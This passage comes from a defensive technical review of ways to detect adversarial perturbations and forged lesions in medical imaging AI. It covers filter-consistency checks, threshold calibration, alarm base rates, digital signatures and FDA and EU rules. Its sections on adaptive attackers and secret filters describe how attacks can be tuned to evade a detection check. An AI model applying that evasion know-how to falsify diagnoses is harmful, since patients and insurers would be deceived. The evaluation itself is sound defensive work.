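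These figures may not hold in a hospital. Li and colleagues took all their genuine slices from one collection and the tumour forgeries from another team's test set, so the detector may partly have learned to tell the collections apart. Pontorno and colleagues used chest scans from a single collection and warn that other hospitals' scan settings could affect the results. In Chen and colleagues' test, the regions the model marked overlapped poorly with the real edits, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so the model may often rely on traces outside the lesion.

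All three detectors also learned from labelled forgeries, whereas the check needs only clean images. The detectors look for traces of image generators, which an adversarial perturbation may not contain. A hospital worried about both forgeries and adversarial perturbations would need a forgery detector as well as the check.

### Visible patches

An adversarial patch changes a small area of the image, with no limit on how much each pixel changes. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska concede that their noise check will work less well against patches, because slight noise hardly affects such large changes. They add that a patch is easy to see in a radiological image. This helps only if somebody looks at the image, and perhaps nobody would in an insurance fraud where software approves the claim.

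### Perturbations that outlast the filter

Even when an attack is of the kind the check was designed for, the filter may not undo enough of it. Take a model with one finding and a cutoff at a logit of 0. A healthy scan has a logit of $-g$, the attack raises it by $A$, and the filter undoes a fraction $r$ of that rise. The filtered copy gets the correct diagnosis only if $(1-r)A < g$, which means

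$$r > 1 - \frac{g}{A}$$

In the earlier example of a healthy scan with a logit of −3, the filter has to undo just over 14% of the attack that stopped early, but more than 75% of the full-length one. If an attack raised the logit by 30, the filter would have to undo more than 90% of that increase.

A larger perturbation budget usually increases $A$, and a weaker filter reduces $r$. These effects help explain why feature squeezing caught almost no attacks on photographs at 16/255, and why faint noise on its own did worse than chance at 4/255 and above.

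In *Medical Aegis*, Yao, He and Zhou (2021) measured how much JPEG compression limits an attacker on retinal photographs. The attacker knew about the compression and tried to raise the average feature value in the network's second-to-last layer, with a perturbation budget of 4/256.

| Filter | Largest rise in the average feature value |
|---|---|
| None | 481% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 199% |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 54% |

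With stronger compression, the attacker could change the features much less, but even at quality 70 they changed by half their normal value. The test measured features rather than diagnoses, so it does not show how many attacks would have succeeded.

Making every filter stronger also made the consistency score worse at finding the models' mistakes on clean photographs. When Kalita and Singh raised the strength of all six of their filters in steps, the AUROC fell from 0.903 at the mildest setting to 0.755 at the strongest. They did not repeat this experiment on attacked images, where stronger filters might have helped.

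### Attackers who know about the check

The attackers described so far aim only to change the diagnosis. An adaptive attacker also tries to keep the new diagnosis stable when the check filters the image. Kalita and Singh tested this kind of attack on four networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs, varying how much weight the attacker gave to stability.

| Perturbation budget | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the prediction | AUROC, attacked against clean images |
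|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | None | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | Intermediate | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | Full | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | None | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | Intermediate | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | Full | 9% | 0.05 |

When the attack put full weight on stability, detection fell far below chance because filtering changed the predictions on attacked images less than those on clean ones. But only 6% to 9% of these attacks still changed the model's original prediction, so the attacker evaded the check mostly with images that did not fool the model.

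The intermediate setting is the greater concern, since 70% to 86% of attacks succeeded and the AUROC was only 0.67. However, that AUROC appears to include the failed attacks, which probably looked the most like clean images. At 8/255, 14% of attacks failed. If all of these had scored below every clean image, the AUROC for the successful attacks would be 0.67/0.86, or 0.78. This is the highest it could be, and it is about the same as the 0.76 for an attacker who ignored the check. The failed attacks may therefore account for some or all of the drop from 0.76 to 0.67, and the study does not show how much harder the successful attacks became to detect.

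Among the attacked images, wrong predictions were still less stable than correct ones, which also supports the idea of a trade-off. Stability distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87 across all settings, while the model's confidence did no better than chance, at 0.06 to 0.50. Kalita and Singh conclude that their attacker could rarely fool the model and keep its prediction stable at the same time. They did not test stronger attackers and do not claim that the check is robust.

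Even a 6% success rate could be enough for some crimes. A fraudster with a copy of the model and hundreds of scans could submit only the ones where the attack worked, but someone trying to change one particular patient's diagnosis would usually fail.

Yao and colleagues report that other published defences for medical images have failed against attackers who knew of them. In their own tests on retinal photographs, four existing detectors that examine a network's features caught between 0% and 44% of such attacks, at a false alarm rate of 10%. When they compressed the images with JPEG first, the same detectors caught between 4% and 86%. Compression helped in nearly every case, but it made none of the four dependable.

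Yao and colleagues combined JPEG compression with a new detector trained against attacks on the detector itself. Its AUROC was at least 0.987 against every adaptive attack they tried on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, including one with full access to the detector. This is the most encouraging medical result, but the same team designed the defence and chose the attacks. Their method is also quite different from the check, since it needs attacked images for training and never compares two diagnoses.

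Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska seem overconfident when they list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the strengths of their noise check in their conclusion, since they never tried to craft one. They argue that noise destroys information, which makes it difficult to create an attack that survives it. But on photographs, ordinary full-length attacks survived faint noise without being designed to. The medical check used stronger noise, which should make evasion harder, but only a test could show by how much.

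### Random and secret filters

Defenders can argue that an attacker cannot prepare for a filter that changes every time or that the hospital keeps secret. This has some merit, because a perturbation that must survive many possible filters is more constrained than one that must survive a single known filter. The extra constraints tend to lower either the attack's success rate or the image quality.

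There is little evidence to support using random filters. Kalita and Singh's attacker did not know which random noise the defender would draw, and detection still collapsed, but this was a weak test because only one of their six filters was random. Results for diffusion denoisers are also discouraging, since much of their apparent protection disappeared once evaluators controlled for the randomness.

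Because the noise is random, a scan near the threshold might also raise an alarm on one run and pass on the next. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska reduce this problem by taking the median over eight draws of noise, but this also makes the score easier for an attacker to predict.

A hospital can easily keep its filter secret, but an attacker might guess it, because only a few types are common and a vendor may install the same settings at every customer. A tampered image whose prediction stays stable under the usual filters might also do so under one the attacker has not identified. None of these studies measured how often that happens with medical images, so a hospital has no basis for assuming that secrecy raises its detection rate.

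## How should a hospital set the threshold and act on an alarm?

The value of an alarm depends on how common tampering is. A hospital has far more clean scans than tampered ones, so even a low false alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than real ones.

### How many alarms are real?

Let $d$ be the detection rate, $f$ the false alarm rate and $t$ the share of scans that someone has tampered with. The share of alarms that are real is

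$$\frac{d\,t}{d\,t + f\,(1-t)}$$

The table uses the average rates from Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's noise check, 94.8% detection and 3.0% false alarms.

| Tampered scans per 100,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 95 | 2,997 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 948 | 2,970 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 9,480 | 2,700 | 78% |

With 10 tampered scans, only about one alarm in 320 is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, staff would spend about 53 hours finding each tampered scan. There is no confirmed attack of this kind on a hospital, so the true number of tampered scans may well be zero, in which case every alarm is false.

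If 10 in every 100,000 scans have been tampered with, the false alarm rate would have to be below 0.01% for half the alarms to be real. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, a hospital would have to run the check on more than 30,000 clean scans without a false alarm.

So in routine screening, an alarm from the check is too weak to justify anything expensive or disruptive. An alarm is stronger evidence when there is already reason to suspect tampering. Suppose a security team finds an unknown device on a CT scanner's network and thinks it may have altered a tenth of the scans that passed through. At that rate, 78% of alarms would be real, and the team could use the check to decide which scans to examine first.

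The check is less useful for clearing scans. In this example, about 0.6% of the scans that pass would still be tampered with, assuming the attack is as easy to detect as those in the study. When Mu and colleagues tested feature squeezing on photographs, using four grey levels, it detected about 13% of BIM attacks with a 5% false alarm rate. At those rates, only 22% of alarms would be real, and 9% of the scans that passed would be tampered with, compared with 10% before the check.

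The total number of alarms can suggest an attack even when no single alarm does. In 1,000 clean scans, a 3% false alarm rate gives about 30 alarms, and the count will usually fall between 19 and 41. If an attacker has altered 50 of the scans, the expected count is 76. Counting alarms works only for attacks on a large share of the scans, because 10 tampered scans in 100,000 add nine alarms to a total that normally varies by about a hundred in either direction. A new scanner can also cause a sudden rise, so staff should rule that out before assuming an attack.

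### Two ways to set the threshold

A hospital can start from the number of alarms its staff can handle. If it takes 300 scans a day and can follow up three alarms, it needs a false alarm rate of about 1%. Lowering the false alarm rate also lowers the detection rate, as Xu and colleagues found on small photographs.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's threshold of two standard deviations gives a false alarm rate of about 5% if the changes on clean images are normally distributed. For other distributions, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the rate is at most 25%.

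Disagreement scores are unlikely to be bell-shaped, because filtering hardly changes the model's output on most clean scans but changes it a lot on a few borderline ones. Suppose the output shifts by 0.01 on 900 clean scans and by 0.60 on another 100, with as many shifts up as down. The standard deviation is 0.19, so a threshold of two standard deviations is 0.38, and the check flags all 100 borderline scans. The false alarm rate is 10%, twice the roughly 5% expected from a bell-shaped distribution.

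In the study, the same rule gave false alarm rates between 0.9% and 5.9%, depending on the model, the type of image and the attack. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska call the rule a good approximation and recommend choosing the threshold by hand for each model, according to whether missed attacks or false alarms matter more.

A quantile rule avoids the assumption about shape:

1. Run the check on $n$ clean scans from the hospital's own scanners. This is the calibration set.
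2. Choose the highest acceptable false alarm rate, $\alpha$.
3. Sort the disagreement scores from lowest to highest and use the score at position $m = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 999 calibration scans and a 3% limit on false alarms, the threshold is the 970th-lowest score. If a new clean scan comes from the same source as the calibration scans, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Thirty of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 3%. Kalita and Singh use this argument, known as split conformal prediction, for a related purpose. It works for any score and doesn't require diagnoses for the calibration scans, but a 3% limit requires at least 33 scans.

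The 3% is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With 999 scans, the rate for a particular set will usually be between 2% and 4%. With 99 scans, it could easily be from 1% to 7%.

The guarantee also depends on new scans resembling the calibration set. It no longer holds after the hospital installs a new scanner, changes how it reconstructs or compresses images, or starts treating a different mix of patients. Updating the diagnostic software also invalidates it, because the new version may give different scores for the same scans. Kalita and Singh warn that the threshold may then be too low. The hospital should recalibrate after every such change and monitor the alarm rate in between, because some vendors won't announce changes that affect the scores.

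The calibration scans must also be free of tampering, so copying them directly from the scanners is safest. If 4% were tampered with and had the highest scores, a threshold meant to allow 3% false alarms would fall among the tampered scores, and about a quarter of similar attacks would pass.

### Predictions that filtering is unlikely to flip

Kalita and Singh use the quantile rule to set the logit margin above which they treat a prediction as safe from flips. An image above that margin gets a "no-flip certificate" without any filtering. The table shows averages over 84 runs, mostly on everyday photographs.

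| Highest allowed chance that a certified image flips | Images certified | Accuracy, certified images | Accuracy, other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

(The chance in the first column is for an image to be both certified and flipped.)

At the 5% level, the certificate covered 63.5% of one set of photographs when used with vision transformers, but only 1.2% of another set when used with convolutional networks. When Kalita and Singh applied the threshold from clean photographs to degraded ones, the certificate covered less than 1%.

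To detect tampering, a hospital should filter every image, even though skipping those with a certificate would save time. A full-length attack gives the wrong diagnosis a large margin, so the tampered scan would probably get a certificate. The guarantee does not apply to such a scan, because it did not come from the same source as the clean calibration images.

It may be more useful to raise an alarm only when filtering changes a prediction whose margin was large enough to earn a certificate. At the 5% level, this happened for only 0.02% of clean images on average and 0.3% in the worst run. The average rate would mean about 20 false alarms per 100,000 scans, instead of 3,000. Nobody seems to have tested how many attacks such an alarm would catch, and it would miss the many strong attacks whose predictions stay the same after filtering.

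### How many scans does a test need?

Before relying on the check, a hospital should measure its false alarm rate on clean scans that it did not use for calibration. To estimate a rate $p$ to within a margin $E$ with 95% confidence, it needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{E^2}$$

scans. For a rate near 3% and a margin of one percentage point, that is about 1,100 scans, which a busy department can collect in a few days.

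The overall false alarm rate can be acceptable even when the rate is high for patients with small lesions or rare diseases. The rates for these subgroups matter, but they are harder to estimate. Estimating a false alarm rate of 10% to within five percentage points takes about 140 scans from the subgroup. If the subgroup makes up 1% of patients, the hospital has to collect about 14,000 scans to get that many, which would take almost a year on a scanner that handles 40 patients a day.

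Searching old radiology reports for the right patients is faster, but it only works if the archive has not compressed their scans in a way that changes the scores. Hospitals with the same scanner and software could also pool their cases, though each would still have to check that the pooled threshold suits its own scans.

A hospital can learn almost nothing about the false-alarm rate from a very small sample. With 11 images of a condition, roughly the number in the retinal test set, seeing no false alarms would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 24%.

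The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives similar advice about diagnostic models in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The FDA warns that acceptable results in some subgroups can hide worse results in others. It also considers test data from a single site generally inadequate and suggests using data from at least three geographically diverse sites. A vendor that includes the check in its product could follow the same advice and publish false alarm rates by scanner, disease and lesion size.

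### What should happen after an alarm?

The simplest response to an alarm is for a radiologist to read the scan without seeing the software's result. An adversarial perturbation leaves the visible anatomy unchanged, so this protects the patient even if nobody finds out whether the scan was tampered with. It adds little work where radiologists already read every scan.

False alarms do more harm where software decides which scans to read first. An attacker may have hidden an urgent finding, so flagged scans should move up the queue. But if 3% of clean scans move up by mistake, other patients wait longer. Human reading is also unreliable against forged tumours, which fooled most of the radiologists in Mirsky and colleagues' tests.

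To find out whether someone altered the file, staff can retrieve the original from the scanner and compare it with the copy the software received. Subtracting one from the other reveals a change of even a single grey level, and no diagnostic model is involved. There are three practical problems:

- Scanners have limited storage, so the original may be gone within days or weeks. The comparison should happen soon after the alarm.
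- Compression and other routine processing also change pixels. Staff need to compare copies from before those steps, or apply the same steps to the original.
- An attacker who intercepts scans on their way out of the scanner, as Mirsky and colleagues did in their hospital test, could alter the retrieved copy in the same way. It should leave the scanner by a different route.

If the scanner and the software have the same pixels, a full security review is rarely worthwhile for one alarm. A review makes sense when the files differ without explanation or when alarms cluster on one scanner or network route. Reviewers need the exact file the software read, the scores before and after filtering, the software version and the filter settings. If the filter adds random noise, they also need the random seed, or they may be unable to reproduce the alarm.

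The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) advises manufacturers that devices should log suspected attacks, store the logs securely off the device and preserve evidence for later investigation. The agency also advises weighing benefits against risks before changing how a device works during a security event. A hospital that switched off its stroke software at every alarm could harm more patients through delay than an attacker would.

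### Delay and computing cost

With six filters, the check runs the model seven times. Kalita and Singh measured a slowdown of 7.9 to 15.2 times on a laptop graphics card. The slowdown is more than seven times because the filters also take time to run. It was greatest for MobileNetV2, a network designed to run fast.

Whether the slowdown matters depends on the software. An X-ray classifier that normally takes a tenth of a second would take one or two seconds. A CT program that normally takes three minutes would take between 24 and 46 minutes at the same slowdown, which is far too long for a suspected stroke. The hospital could run the filtered copies in parallel on more hardware. It could also release the result immediately and finish the check afterwards, but a doctor might then act on a false result before the check finishes.

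A hospital that cannot modify its vendor's software could submit the filtered copies as extra scans. It would have to keep their results out of the patient's record and might have to pay for each extra scan. If the software returns only "positive" or "negative", the hospital can detect when filtering flips the result but not when it changes the probability by a smaller amount.

### Digital signatures

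A hospital can check whether a file has changed without using a diagnostic model. In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) recommend digital signatures instead of machine-learning defences. The scanner computes a hash, a short code that depends on every part of the signed data, and creates the signature by encrypting the hash with a private key that only the scanner holds. The diagnostic software decrypts the signature with a matching public key, computes the hash of the file it received and compares the two hashes. If they differ, the file has changed since the scanner signed it.

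A digital signature exposes changes that the filtering check would miss, including forged tumours, strong perturbations and attacks designed to survive filtering. It has no threshold to set, and scanner noise or rare diseases cannot cause a false alarm. Levy and colleagues argue that medical imaging is unusually well suited to signatures because the hospital controls an image from its creation to its analysis. In face recognition, the attacker often supplies the image.

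DICOM has had a field for digital signatures since 2001, but Levy and colleagues noted in 2022 that only some scanners could create them. A signature is also useless unless the receiving software verifies it. Levy and colleagues recommend verifying signatures at every workstation and diagnostic program before analysis, and securing the PACS with encryption and regular updates.

Any later change to the signed data, malicious or not, invalidates the signature. Lossy compression changes the pixels, so the archive would have to verify the old signature and add its own. The diagnostic software would then have to trust the archive as well as the scanner. Failed signatures could also have a base-rate problem, because most would probably come from routine software resaving a file rather than from tampering. But a technician can trace and fix that kind of fault, unlike a borderline diagnosis.

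A signature cannot reveal tampering that happened before signing, such as a patch on a camera lens or malicious software inside the scanner. An attacker who steals the private key can also sign altered images. In its cybersecurity guidance, the FDA notes that cryptographic checks verify that data are intact but not that they are valid. It also warns against relying on cyclic redundancy checks, simple codes that detect accidental errors, because they do not protect against deliberate changes.

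The check could still be useful for scans without signatures and for perturbations added before signing. In other cases, verifying a signature gives a clearer result with a tiny fraction of the computation.

### Watermarks can cause the problem they are meant to prevent

An invisible watermark also helps show where an image came from and whether someone has altered it, but it changes the pixels. In *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022) hid messages of 100 to 1,000 bits in chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and lung CT scans, then tested three networks trained on images without watermarks.

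CT scans were the most sensitive to watermarks. Accuracy fell by almost 50% in the worst case, and even the weakest watermark lowered the accuracy of MobileNetV2 by 12.2%. On brain MRI scans, watermarks too faint to see had little effect.

Apostolidis and Papakostas tried many watermark positions and reported the most harmful ones, so a watermark in an ordinary position would probably do less damage. Given their results, a hospital should still test its diagnostic software on watermarked images before adopting watermarks. Watermarks could also set off the check, because a filter that removes part of the watermark may change the prediction. A digital signature avoids both problems because it is stored in a separate field and doesn't change the pixels.

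### What regulators require

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of "cyber devices" to maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity and to provide security patches. The FDA's nonbinding cybersecurity guidance of February 2026 explains how manufacturers can meet such requirements. It recommends verifying the integrity of all incoming data, confirming that they came from a trusted source, and checking that values fall within safe limits where appropriate. An adversarial perturbation would pass the range check because every altered pixel still has a normal brightness.

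In its 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA addresses these attacks under the name "model evasion". It suggests training models on attacked images and strictly checking that inputs match expected patterns, and warns that such training can reduce accuracy. It also asks manufacturers to explain their security testing, which should include at least malformed inputs and simulated break-ins. Comparing predictions before and after filtering could count as an input check, but the FDA does not specifically ask for it in the draft.

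This document was still a draft on 22 October 2026, according to the security company Blue Goat Cyber. The FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. Reviewers have not waited for the final text, and the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, says it has seen a dramatic increase in security questions about AI devices, including devices that never connect to the internet.

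The EU AI Act is more explicit. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. It does not prescribe a method, a detection rate or a false alarm rate. A manufacturer could use the check as one of these measures, but would have to show that it works for its own product.

That rule does not yet apply to medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes a July 2026 amendment that changed when and how parts of the Act take effect. According to the trade association Leaseurope, the deadline is now 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI systems embedded in products and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems.

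The requirements for diagnostic software could still change. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* explains that the amendment lets the European Commission limit the Act's requirements in certain areas, including medical devices, where other EU laws already contain similar ones. The law firm Taylor Wessing also points to a December 2025 Commission proposal that would make the medical device rules the primary framework for these products.
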